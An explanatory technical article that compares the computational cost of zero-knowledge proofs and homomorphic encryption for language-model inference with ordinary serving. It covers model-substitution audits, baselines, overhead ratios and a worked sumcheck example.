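# The cost of zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption for machine learning, compared with ordinary inference

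## What proofs and encryption add to running a model

Zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption are cryptographic techniques for people who use a machine-learning model on a computer they do not control. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company running the model show that a stated model produced a given answer, without handing over the model. Homomorphic encryption lets the company run the model on a question it cannot read. Both techniques now work on language models with billions of parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights, that determine how a model behaves), but they need far more computation than inference, which is running a trained model on an input in the ordinary way to get an output.

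Most people who use a large model have little choice about where it runs. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $0.55 million to $1 million for the hardware to run Kimi K3, a leading open model. It also reports that a laptop without a graphics card took nearly an hour to write a reply of about a hundred words with the much smaller Qwen3-32B. So customers send their text to a provider, which can read it, and they cannot tell which model wrote the reply.

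### Which model answered, and who read the question

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial models, lists many ways a provider can save money on a request without telling anyone. The provider can answer from a smaller model, store the weights at lower precision than it advertised, skip layers, cut off the early part of a long conversation, shorten the model's hidden reasoning, or return a cached reply to a similar question. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) also mentions a provider that substitutes a stronger model to inflate its results. Such swaps matter most to outside evaluators, who test a model for safety but then cannot confirm that the public gets the same one.

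Statistical audits catch some model substitutions. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in situations where it must choose a software tool to call, and compares its pattern of choices with that of a trusted reference copy. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions evaluated. A provider that swaps the model on only a few requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. When a provider swapped the model on 10 per cent of requests, this test detected it with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services.

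These results are respectable, but they are evidence about a provider's conduct over a batch of requests. A customer about to act on one answer learns very little from them, and *API-TAIL* describes partial substitution as invisible in any single response.

The prompt is exposed because an ordinary model works only on readable data. Web encryption protects the prompt on its way to the server, but the server then decrypts it. Cohere's *Security Model* states that whoever runs the host machine "can read anything in host memory" unless special hardware protections are in place. The provider could then sell the text to advertisers, train new models on it or give it to the police on a legal order, according to Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*. The customer has no way to check a provider's promise not to do these things.

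### One request, in two phases

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are often parts of words. An example request has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200. In the prefill phase, the server passes all the prompt tokens through the model together, saves some intermediate results for each, and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, the server feeds that token back in and combines it with the saved results to produce the next one, repeating this until the reply is complete. The whole request takes one large pass through the model and 199 small ones.

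Prefill and decode need roughly the same arithmetic per token, but decode is slower. During prefill, the graphics processor (GPU) fetches each weight from memory once and uses it on a thousand tokens. When it decodes a single request, it fetches the weights again for every token. Providers reduce this slowdown by decoding many customers' requests at the same time. In both phases, most of the work is multiplying large tables of weights by the numbers that represent each token. According to Merbaum and colleagues, only a small part of the computation is in steps such as normalisation and activation functions, which are not plain additions and multiplications.

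A provider can make a proof after the reply is finished, so the proving software can process every position in the prompt and reply together, much as prefill does. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic measured no difference in speed between testing FlashProve, its prototype proof system, on every token of a reply and testing it on one. Proofs are therefore best compared with prefill. Encrypted inference can't process the whole reply at once, because the server has to produce it token by token under encryption.

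### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who produces it, and a verifier, who checks it. In hosted inference the provider is the prover and the customer is the verifier. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the claim as follows:

$$f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$$

Here $x$ is the customer's input, $\hat{y}$ is the answer, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The customer and the provider both know $x$ and $\hat{y}$, but only the provider knows $\theta$.

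On its own this claim is too weak to stop substitution. A provider that is free to choose $\theta$ could run a cheap model and prove, quite truthfully, that some set of weights gave this answer. It has to fix the weights beforehand, and it does so with a commitment: a short fingerprint $c$, which the provider computes from the weights and a secret random value $r$ and then publishes. The commitment binds the provider, because finding a different set of weights with the same fingerprint is computationally out of reach. It also hides the weights from everyone else. The full claim is then that the provider knows a $\theta$ and an $r$ for which

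$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(\theta, r) \quad\text{and}\quad f_\theta(x) = \hat{y}.$$

For a 400-billion-parameter model, a FlashProve customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That is short compared with the model's weights, which would fill about 200 GB at four bits each.

For each request, the provider runs the model and returns the answer with a proof. The customer's computer then runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, and accepts or rejects it. An honest proof should always pass. The proof should also be succinct, which Lean's *ArkLib* describes as being far smaller than the computation and taking much less computation to check than a rerun. Otherwise the customer would need the provider's hardware to check the proof.

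The guarantee against cheating, called soundness, is that a false claim passes only with negligible probability. If designers set that probability low enough, provers can't get around the guarantee by trying many times. Song's system checks a random sample of the computation to save work. Under its bound, a provider that makes up to $2^{64}$ attempts has at most a $2^{-40}$ chance, about one in a trillion, of getting an answer accepted when at least half of the sampled kind of work was done wrongly. Systems that prove the whole computation allow no share of the work to be wrong.

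So the customer learns that the answer came from the weights behind $c$ without learning anything about their values. Other facts may still be visible. For example, FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

The proof also does not connect the fingerprint $c$ to a name or a reputation. If the provider commits to a poor model and calls it by a famous name, every proof will still pass. Someone has to link $c$ to the model customers think they are buying. For instance, an evaluator could publish test results for the model behind $c$. Peng and colleagues describe proofs that could help, in which a provider shows that a committed model achieved a stated accuracy on a stated test.

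The model in the proof also differs from the model on the server. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while production servers use floating-point numbers and round as they go. Song objects that the existing full proofs therefore cover an integer version of the model, not the one being served. On a long reply, or where two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the two versions can produce different tokens, and then an honest provider cannot give a valid proof. This seems a serious objection to adding proofs to an existing service, but less serious for a provider willing to serve the integer version.

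### What homomorphic encryption hides

With homomorphic encryption, the customer's device generates a secret key, which stays on the device, and other keys that let the server compute on encrypted data but not decrypt it. The device encrypts the readable prompt (the plaintext) into ciphertext and sends that to the server. The server runs the model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result, which the device decrypts.

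This is possible because adding or multiplying ciphertexts has the effect of adding or multiplying the numbers inside them. A model is mostly additions and multiplications, so the server can apply its own readable weights to an input it cannot read. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Eval}(f, \mathrm{Enc}(x))) = f(x),$$

where Enc and Dec are encryption and decryption on the customer's device and Eval is the server's work. (The scheme behind most encrypted language models gives a close approximation to $f(x)$ instead of the exact value.) The weights never leave the server, so the provider keeps its model to itself as well. It still sees that a request came in, and usually about how long it was.

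The privacy that homomorphic encryption provides depends on who holds the secret key. Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot that the start-up Belfort Labs opened for public trial, takes an hour to create a set of keys, so the company used one set for everyone in the demonstration and kept it. Belfort could therefore read the conversations, as Clubic warned.

### Correctness and confidentiality

Suppose a provider promises to run model $f$ on encrypted prompts but secretly runs a cheaper model $g$. The customer's device decrypts $g(x)$, which is fluent text on the right subject. The encryption kept the prompt private, but nothing in the ciphertext shows which weights the server used. Encryption alone therefore leaves the customer as exposed to substitution as before, and statistical audits may be the only check left.

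With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider sees the prompt, because it needs the readable text to run the model and prove the result. "Zero-knowledge" refers to what the verifier does not learn. In hosted inference the verifier is the customer, so the proof protects the provider's secret.

Published comparisons often blur the difference between what proofs and encryption keep private. A table in Peng and colleagues' survey of security techniques gives the main property of zero-knowledge proofs as "privacy plus verifiable computation", with "moderate to high" overhead. It rates homomorphic encryption's overhead as "very high" and says it offers no verification. In the survey's own example of verifiable inference, the prompt is public and the weights are private, so the table could mislead a reader who wants to keep a prompt secret into thinking that proofs offer everything encryption does with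 less overhead. Proofs can protect personal data when the person who holds the data is also the prover. For example, a patient could run a public diagnostic model on her own scan and prove the result to an insurer, but she would have to run the model and generate the proof herself.

Merbaum and colleagues separate verification from privacy by giving their system two modes. In one, the customer can verify the answer, but the server sees the prompt, as it does today. In the other, the customer also masks the prompt. They contrast this with MOSAIC, which hides both the prompt and the model from the machines doing the computation but does not check their results.

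A customer who wants both guarantees can ask for a proof about the encrypted computation, and researchers have built systems that provide one. The prover then has to cover a calculation that encryption has already made much larger. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this computation by building a check on top of the privacy mechanism, which gives a weaker guarantee than a zero-knowledge proof. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a chip, also offers some of both guarantees. It shields its contents from the host and signs a statement of which software it has loaded, but anyone relying on it has to trust the chip maker.

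| Method | What it guarantees | Who pays for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this answer | The provider, in GPU time for every proof; the customer runs a short check | The provider reads the prompt; somebody must tie the commitment to a known model |
| Homomorphic encryption | The server cannot read the prompt or the reply | The provider, in GPU time; the customer, in waiting time and key handling | The server may run any model it likes |
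| Hardware attestation (TEE) | Approved software is running, shielded from the host | The provider, in suitable chips and a small slowdown | Flaws in the chip, physical attacks, and trust in its maker |

Hardware attestation typically adds a few per cent of overhead to inference, and Clubic describes chatbots that use it as performing close to ordinary ones. Among proof systems with a published measurement against a production engine, FlashProve is the fastest. It needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used engine, spends on prefill, according to Ticong's account of Anthropic's figures.

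Encrypted inference costs far more per GPU. Bel-0 has only about 8 billion parameters, but running it costs Belfort more than 600 times as much as running an ordinary model, according to WIRED figures cited by Clubic. It is also about 70 times slower, writing about two words a second compared with 140 for an ordinary chatbot. That slowdown resembles the lower figure for FlashProve, but the two aren't comparable because Bel-0's figure measures how long a customer waits, regardless of how many GPUs work on the reply.

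## Measuring ordinary inference and calculating the overhead

FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 is the GPU time for a proof divided by the GPU time for vLLM's prefill. If Anthropic had chosen a slower way of running the model as its baseline, the ratio for the same proof would have been lower. Interpreting an overhead ratio therefore requires knowing how ordinary inference was measured.

### Profiling the ordinary run

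A profiler is a program that records which operations a machine carries out and how long each takes. Engineers profile language models at three levels: single GPU operations, one complete request, and a server handling many requests.

On a GPU, each operation runs as a small program, or kernel. A sample profile in vLLM's documentation gives the total time spent in each kernel. The four busiest kernels all multiply matrices and together take about 83 per cent of the GPU's time. The activation function takes 5 per cent, the attention kernel (which lets each token draw on earlier ones) about 4 per cent, and normalisation less than 3 per cent. A profile like this shows which operations a proof or an encryption scheme will have to reproduce. Extrapolating from a single timing is risky, though. The busiest kernel ran 17,505 times, and individual runs took from 0.03 to 3.1 milliseconds, presumably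 because the inputs differed in size.

NVIDIA's Nsight Systems shows all the kernels on a timeline, while its Nsight Compute examines a single kernel and measures, for example, how much of the memory bandwidth it uses. But Nsight Compute misses the hand-offs between the GPU and the CPU (the machine's general-purpose processor), as *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) points out. It also gets slower as the number of distinct kernels grows, and even the small language model GPT-2 produces hundreds. PyTorch Profiler covers both the CPU and the GPU.

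Profiling tools can fail without warning. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), running Nsight Systems and PyTorch Profiler in the same process leaves the second profiler's record empty, with no error message. In *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026), adding up the times of individual events gave exactly twice the GPU time in the profiler's printed total. Using the doubled figure as a baseline would halve the calculated overhead ratio.

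Profiling one request from start to finish separates prefill from decode. The usual measures are time to first token, which runs from the arrival of the request to the first output, and time per output token, which is the mean gap between tokens after that. For each recording, *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes starting a temporary vLLM server, letting it settle for 30 seconds and sending three warm-up requests before recording one. Markers in the record show when the request began, when the first output appeared and when the reply ended, which keeps start-up work out of the measurement. The result also depends on the lengths of the prompt and reply. An example command in vLLM's documentation uses 512 input tokens and 8 output tokens, which is fine for studying prefill but would be a poor guide to the time a chatbot takes to write 200 tokens.

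Requests on a loaded server share the GPU and delay each other. *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler that attaches to Alibaba's running servers, typically records for 30 seconds, and detaches. The median recording covered more than 700 inference steps. In one service, a slow cache operation delayed commands to the GPUs and left them idle, which testing a single kernel would not have revealed. The team found inefficiencies in 23 per cent of about 17,000 recordings, and Alibaba kept making its main models faster for up to eight weeks after release. A baseline measured in a model's first week is therefore probably too slow, which would make the calculated overhead too low.

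Profilers also add time to inference. Wang and colleagues measured an increase of less than 0.5 per cent in the time to first token and less than 7 per cent in the time per output token. *ProfInfer* (2026) reports up to 4 per cent for its own tool on single-board computers, around 8 per cent for the profiler in ONNX Runtime, and 13 per cent for a function in llama.cpp that writes out the model's structure. ONNX Runtime and llama.cpp are programs for running models. vLLM's developers call the overhead of Nsight Systems low and that of PyTorch Profiler medium, without giving numbers. They warn ordinary users that profiling slows inference significantly.

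The safe procedure is to time requests with no profiler running and use the profiles only to explain where the time went, as *Beneath the Tokens* does. Engineers can also record just part of a run. NVIDIA's documentation for its TensorRT LLM engine, for instance, shows how to capture iterations 100 to 150. Timing requests with the profiler running causes a limited error, far smaller than the error from ignoring batching. If the baseline is 7 per cent too long, a ratio of 100 becomes 93.

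### An 8-billion-parameter baseline

To process one token, a model with 8 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or about 16 billion per token. Attention adds some more, depending on the length of the text. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the weights take up 16 GB.

NVIDIA's H100 GPU can read 3.35 TB of data a second from its memory. When it decodes for a single user, it has to read all the weights for every new token, so its speed cannot exceed

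$$\frac{3{,}350\ \text{GB per second}}{16\ \text{GB per token}} \approx 209\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

At one token every 4.8 milliseconds, the GPU performs about 3.3 trillion operations a second, well under 1 per cent of its maximum rate.

If the GPU decodes for 64 customers at once, each reading of the weights yields 64 tokens. With nothing else to read, it could write 13,400 tokens a second. It does have something else to read, however: the results it saved for the earlier tokens of each request. In Llama 3.1 8B these take about 131 KB per token. A request with a 1,000-token prompt that is halfway through a 200-token reply has about 0.144 GB of them. For $b$ such requests at once, the ceiling is

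$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{3{,}350\,b}{16 + 0.144\,b}.$$

The following table gives this ceiling for a few batch sizes. The last column assumes that the GPU costs $3 an hour, a round number for illustration.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 | 208 | $4.01 |
| 8 | 1,560 | 195 | $0.53 |
| 64 | 8,500 | 133 | $0.10 |
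| 256 | 16,200 | 63 | $0.05 |

Going from one request to 64 cuts the GPU time per token by a factor of about 40, while each user's reply slows down by about a third. After that the gains shrink, because the GPU has to read a separate set of saved results for each extra request. Under this formula, throughput can't exceed about 23,000 tokens a second at any batch size. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found a similar plateau in real GPU traces. As batches grew, the matrix multiplications did more arithmetic per byte read, but the arithmetic per byte for attention stayed nearly constant. Attention used up the memory bandwidth and left much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

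Published benchmarks confirm that batching greatly increases throughput. NVIDIA's table of 2026 results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, lists 160,403 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 GPUs, or about 20,050 per GPU. Eight of the newer B300s reached 166,745, or about 20,840 each. A B200 reads 8 TB of memory a second, so with 16-bit weights it could generate at most 500 tokens a second for one user. MLPerf allows lower precision if the results meet a minimum accuracy, so smaller weights could account for some of the fortyfold difference. Even with 4-bit weights, one user could get at most 2,000 tokens a second, so batching still provides at least a tenfold gain.

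The results above come from a test in which the server has all the requests at the start and no response-time limits. Such limits usually lower throughput. On DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, 72 GB200 GPUs generated 486,141 tokens a second without limits. They generated 336,106, or 31 per cent fewer, when the first token had to appear within two seconds and later ones at intervals of at most 80 milliseconds.

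Long prompts have an even larger effect. NVIDIA has also published results from STAC-AI, a finance industry benchmark that measures speed by counting the words in the replies. Running Llama 3.1 8B, two GH200 chips generated 8,237 words a second when the prompts contained paragraphs from company filings, but only 304 when they contained whole filings. The rate for eight B200s dropped from 52,823 to 2,220. The chips had to process far more text in the second test, and a count of output words excludes that work. A baseline measured per request, with the lengths of the prompt and reply stated, is safer.

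### Four overhead ratios

All the ratios below divide the cost of the proof, or of the encrypted run, by the cost of the ordinary run. For GPU time, the quantity to compare is GPU-seconds per request:

$$R_{\text{GPU}} = \frac{G_{\text{secure}}}{G_{\text{base}}}, \qquad G = \frac{\text{number of GPUs} \times \text{seconds}}{\text{requests completed}}.$$

The subscript "secure" refers to the proof or the encrypted run, and "base" to the baseline. In the STAC-AI test, the two GH200s completed 51.5 short requests per second, so $G_{\text{base}}$ was 0.039 GPU-seconds per request. With whole filings, they completed 0.784 requests per second, so $G_{\text{base}}$ was 2.55 GPU-seconds per request.

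For waiting time, the ratio is

$$R_{\text{wait}} = \frac{T_{\text{secure}}}{T_{\text{base}}}.$$

For ordinary and encrypted inference, $T$ is the time from when the customer sends the prompt to when she can read the whole reply. For a proof, $T_{\text{secure}}$ is the time from when the reply is finished to when the customer finishes checking the proof. She can read the reply during that time, but she shouldn't rely on it yet.

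The ratios for GPU time and waiting time can differ a great deal. In a batch of 64, a 200-token reply takes about 1.5 seconds to write, but its share of the GPU's decoding time is 0.024 seconds. If a proof occupies one GPU for three seconds, $R_{\text{wait}}$ is 2 and $R_{\text{GPU}}$ is about 125, measured against decoding alone. A provider could shorten the wait by splitting the proof across more GPUs, but that would not reduce the GPU time. Bel-0 shows such a gap in practice, with ratios of more than 600 in running cost and about 70 in speed.

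The ratio for money brings in prices:

$$R_{\text{money}} = \frac{p_{\text{secure}}\,G_{\text{secure}} + e}{p_{\text{base}}\,G_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the price of a GPU-second and $e$ covers extra costs such as storing and sending proofs. If both jobs run on the same kind of GPU and the extra costs are small, this equals $R_{\text{GPU}}$. It will be lower if the proofs can run on cheaper chips, or at night on otherwise idle ones.

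For memory, the comparison is between peaks:

$$R_{\text{mem}} = \frac{M_{\text{secure}}}{M_{\text{base}}}.$$

Peak memory determines whether a job fits on a machine. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) summarises tests by the start-up Modulus Labs on a network with 18 million parameters. Proving one run took 48 GB of memory with the halo2 proof system and 56 GB with Plonky2. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 0.072 GB, so the proofs needed roughly 670 and 780 times as much memory as the parameters.

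A provider that makes proofs still has to run the model, so its total computation is $1 + R$ times the baseline. An encrypted run replaces the ordinary one, so the total is $R$ times the baseline. The extra 1 hardly matters when $R$ is 100, but for a light check that takes half as much computation as inference, it raises the total from 0.5 to 1.5 times the baseline.

Older articles often give a single figure for "prover overhead". The 2022 a16z crypto article *Measuring SNARK performance* defines it as proving time divided by the time to run the program directly, and says that it can reach 1 million to 10 million or more. (SNARKs are a family of short proofs.) At that overhead, a program that runs for one second on a laptop would need tens or hundreds of days of single-threaded computing to prove. The ratio corresponds to $R_{\text{GPU}}$, with processor time in place of GPU time, so spreading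 the work over many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the ratio. The figure is for general-purpose proofs of arbitrary programs, and the same article notes that specialised methods for matrix multiplication are vastly faster.

### Spreading one-off setup over requests

Many systems have to do some work once before they can handle any requests. If that setup takes $S$ GPU-seconds and then serves $N$ requests, the ratio becomes

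$$R_{\text{GPU}}(N) = \frac{G_{\text{secure}} + S/N}{G_{\text{base}}}.$$

The size of $S$ varies widely. *Community Proposal*, a framework for benchmarking proof systems, notes that some need no preprocessing, while in others it takes as much computation as the computation they prove. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology company noze, gives figures for NanoZK, a recent system that proves a model layer by layer. One component of a layer takes about 6.3 seconds to prove, or 43 seconds with setup, so the setup alone takes nearly 37 seconds. Spreading the setup over 10 proofs brings the time for each to about 10 seconds, and spreading it over 1,000 brings it to 6.34 seconds.

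A provider can spread the setup work for a model over all its customers, but it may have to repeat that work whenever it updates the weights. Setup for a particular customer can be spread only over that customer's queries. If each Bel-0 user had her own keys, the overhead for a user who asked one question would include the whole hour it takes to create them.

### How one proof can give very different ratios

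All timings in this example and the table are invented. Suppose a provider serves an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. On a well-filled server, a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply uses 0.07 GPU-seconds. One proof covers all 1,200 tokens and takes 7 seconds on the same kind of GPU, so $R_{\text{GPU}}$ is 100. The other rows of this table show the overhead of the same proof under different comparisons.

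| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proof against the batched server | 7 ÷ 0.07 | 100 |
| Proof against a GPU serving one user | 7 ÷ 0.7 | 10 |
| Proof against an unoptimised research script | 7 ÷ 3.5 | 2 |
| Proof on a GPU against the model on a CPU | 7 ÷ 35 | 0.2 |
| Proof against one prefill pass over the 1,200 tokens | 7 ÷ 0.05 | 140 |
| Proof of the 8-bit model against the 16-bit original | 7 ÷ 0.1 | 70 |
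| Proof of one layer out of 32 against the whole model | 0.2 ÷ 0.07 | 3 |
| The 7 seconds counted again for each reply token | 7 × 200 ÷ 0.07 | 20,000 |

The slower the baseline, the smaller the overhead of proving appears. When the baseline is inference on a CPU, proving even seems faster than running the model. Differences in hardware also make comparisons between proof systems unreliable. noze quotes a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one CPU core. It also quotes the start-up Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on an H100. Multiplying the two numbers gives an apparent speedup of almost 8,000 times within about a year, but as noze says, the hardware, model and test conditions all differ, so the result does not measure progress.

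The table's comparison with prefill is the right one for judging a proof system, but a provider that wants to know what proofs would add to its bill needs a comparison with the whole request. One system's ratio against prefill shouldn't be ranked alongside another's ratio against single-user decode, because the decode ratio could easily be ten times lower for the same proof.

The right precision for the baseline is harder to settle. Most proofs cover a quantised model, which calculates with low-precision numbers and, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, can give different outputs from the original. Ordinary servers also use quantisation. For example, NVIDIA's STAC-AI runs used 8-bit weights on the GH200 and 4-bit weights on the B200. The fair baseline is therefore usually the quantised model on a fast engine, and comparing the proof with the 16-bit original understates the overhead.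 But some providers serve the original because their customers need its quality. For them the right ratio is 70, although it doesn't account for the quality lost by quantising the model.

Proving times for single layers can mislead readers, even in careful papers. NanoZK projects about 68 seconds to prove one block of a model that represents each token with 768 numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks of that width, so proving them one after another would take nearly 14 minutes. According to noze, the paper itself states that "full soundness still requires verifying every layer".

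The largest error in the table comes from counting a whole-sequence proof once per token. The opposite mistake is to quote the proving time for one token as the time for a whole answer when the system needs a new proof for each token. noze multiplies the 150 seconds per token reported by Xie and colleagues by a thousand to get more than 41 hours for a thousand-token answer, but warns that this assumes a constant proving time per token, which the preprint does not measure. Per-token estimates derived from zkLLM, an earlier proof system, need the same caution.

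### A factor of 75 or a factor of 1,000

In *The Cost of Intelligence* (2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues at Modulus Labs tested six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with activation functions. The memory figures for halo2 and Plonky2 come from these tests. They published the paper on 31 January 2023, but the Cryptology ePrint Archive did not receive it until 27 May 2026. Its archive number, 2026/1063, makes it look new, and a chart of proving costs by year of posting would place it more than three years too late.

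According to noze, the paper gives about 0.008 seconds for an ordinary run of a small network and 0.6 seconds for proving that run with the method of zkCNN, a system designed for neural networks. Proving therefore takes about 75 times as long as the run itself, but the paper describes these timings as "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup". Rounding can't explain the difference, because the nearest power of ten to 75 is 100.

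noze also recalculated the paper's cost equations. They gave the same ratio of 75, but the absolute values were off by a factor of ten. A tenfold slip in just one of the two timings would turn 75 into 750, which an author might well describe as on the order of 1,000. This is only a guess at what happened.

The figure of 1,000 does not fit the paper's other results either. For a network with 15 million parameters, Plonky2 took about 50 seconds to produce a proof and halo2 took about 275. Running such a network once takes about 30 million operations, which an ordinary laptop should finish in less than a hundredth of a second. The ratios would then be at least 5,000 for Plonky2 and 27,500 for halo2. Since 1,000 seems too high for zkCNN and too low for these two, the paper's individual timings are more useful than its summary.

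Even the ratio of 75 calls for caution, since noze found no dimensions for the small network in the paper. The ratio falls within FlashProve's range of 70 to 95, but that does not mean that proof systems failed to improve between 2023 and 2026, because Cao and colleagues' ratio is for a network that runs in eight milliseconds, while FlashProve's range is for large language models compared with one of the fastest engines available.

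## Where the prover's extra work comes from

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication, and a prover can show that a matrix product is correct using far fewer operations than computing it took. If models did nothing else, proofs might add fairly little work. The large overheads come mainly from the kind of arithmetic a proof uses, from commitments, and from the steps between the matrix products.

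### One layer in a proof

A transformer layer is the block that a language model repeats dozens of times. It normalises its inputs, multiplies them by weight matrices, and applies attention and an activation function. Attention includes softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials and a division.

The prover first restates the layer in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with results that wrap round at $p$. This step, called arithmetisation, leaves only additions and multiplications. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that proves answers from GPT-2, writes each real number as $x = S(q - z)$, where $q$ is a 16-bit integer and a whole table of numbers shares the scale $S$ and offset $z$. Multiplying two 16-bit integers gives a result of up to 32 bits, so the prover has to rescale and round it before the next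 step. Every output of every matrix product needs this rounding, which is neither an addition nor a multiplication.

Quantisation hardly affected GPT-2's quality in their tests. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one standard dataset and by 0.4 or less on two others. But individual replies can still change, as Song objected. Ticong reports that FlashProve's team scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and that none matched the integer model's first choice at every token.

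General-purpose proof systems add work to arithmetisation because they simulate a small processor and prove each step it takes. In 2022, a16z crypto estimated that each step requires 50 to 100 additions or multiplications for StarkWare's Cairo processor and at least 500 for RISC Zero's. Systems designed for neural networks encode each layer's equations directly, without simulating a processor.

Next, the prover runs the integer model, records the intermediate values and commits to them. It commits to the weights only once per model. According to Help Net Security, this takes FlashProve about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, which works out at 0.15 milliseconds per request. The intermediate values differ between requests, so the prover has to make new commitments to them for each one.

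The prover then shows that the recorded values are consistent with each other, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup arguments for most of the rest. Each partial proof ends with a claim about the value of some committed data at a random point. The prover combines the claims and "opens" the commitment, revealing the value at that point with evidence that it belongs to the committed data. In zkGPT and similar systems, the prover works back layer by layer from the model's output to the input and the weights. Peng and colleagues say that so many proof systems for neural networks use sumcheck because of this layered structure.

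### Sumcheck on a small matrix product

Suppose the prover claims that $AB = C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier could multiply the matrices again, but for large ones that would take as much work as the original product. Instead, it reduces each matrix to a random blend of its rows and columns. Blending two rows at a point $r$ means taking $1-r$ times the first plus $r$ times the second. This gives the first row at $r=0$, the second at $r=1$, and a mixture at any other value. Writing $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$ for the blended matrices, a correct product satisfies

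$$\tilde C(r, r') = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}} \tilde A(r, c)\,\tilde B(c, r').$$

The check goes as follows. The numbers are small enough here to ignore the wrapping at $p$.

1. The verifier picks $r=2$ for the rows and $r'=3$ for the columns. Blending the rows of $C$ gives $-1\times(19,22)+2\times(43,50)=(67,78)$. Blending those two numbers gives $-2\times67+3\times78=100$.
2. The prover blends the rows of $A$ at 2, which gives $(5,6)$, and the columns of $B$ at 3, which gives $(8,10)$. It now has to show that $5\times8+6\times10=100$.
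3. The prover draws a straight line through each pair: $5+z$ passes through 5 and 6 at $z=0$ and $z=1$, and $8+2z$ passes through 8 and 10. It multiplies the lines and sends $q(z)=40+18z+2z^2$. The verifier checks that $q(0)+q(1)=40+60=100$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, 4, and computes $q(4)=144$. The prover opens its commitments to show that $A$ blended at $(2,4)$ is 9 and $B$ blended at $(4,3)$ is 16. Since $9\times16=144$, the verifier accepts.

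Suppose the prover had changed the 50 in $C$ to 51. The blend in the first step would be 106, so the prover would need a quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. It could send $43+18z+2z^2$, but at $z=4$ that gives 147, and the commitments still give 144. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so a false quadratic passes this step with a probability of at most $2/p$, which is negligible for the 254-bit primes common in these systems. The prover must send the quadratic before the verifier picks 4, because if it knew the choice in advance, it could choose a false quadratic that passes.

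With 4,096 columns in $A$, the sum has 4,096 terms. The prover and verifier then go through twelve rounds before the prover opens anything. In each round, the prover sends a quadratic, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of terms halves. To avoid a live exchange, most systems use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover computes each "random" number by hashing all the messages so far.

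### Seventeen billion multiplications, 25 million entries

After the blending, the prover works only with short lists. The prover's main work is reading every entry of the matrices once, so it grows with the number of entries instead of the number of multiplications. For an $n\times m$ matrix times an $m\times k$ matrix, ordinary inference needs $nmk$ multiply-adds, while the three matrices have $nm+mk+nk$ entries in total.

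Take a 1,024-token text and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. The product takes 17.2 billion multiply-adds. The inputs have 4.2 million entries, the weights 16.8 million and the outputs 4.2 million, or 25.2 million in all. The advantage depends heavily on how many tokens one proof covers:

| Tokens in the proof | Multiply-adds | Matrix entries | Multiply-adds per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 1 |
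| 64 | 1.07 billion | 17.3 million | 62 |
| 1,024 | 17.2 billion | 25.2 million | 683 |

Sumcheck saves no work for a single token, because the prover has to go through the whole weight matrix just as inference does. This is a strong reason to prove a whole reply at once.

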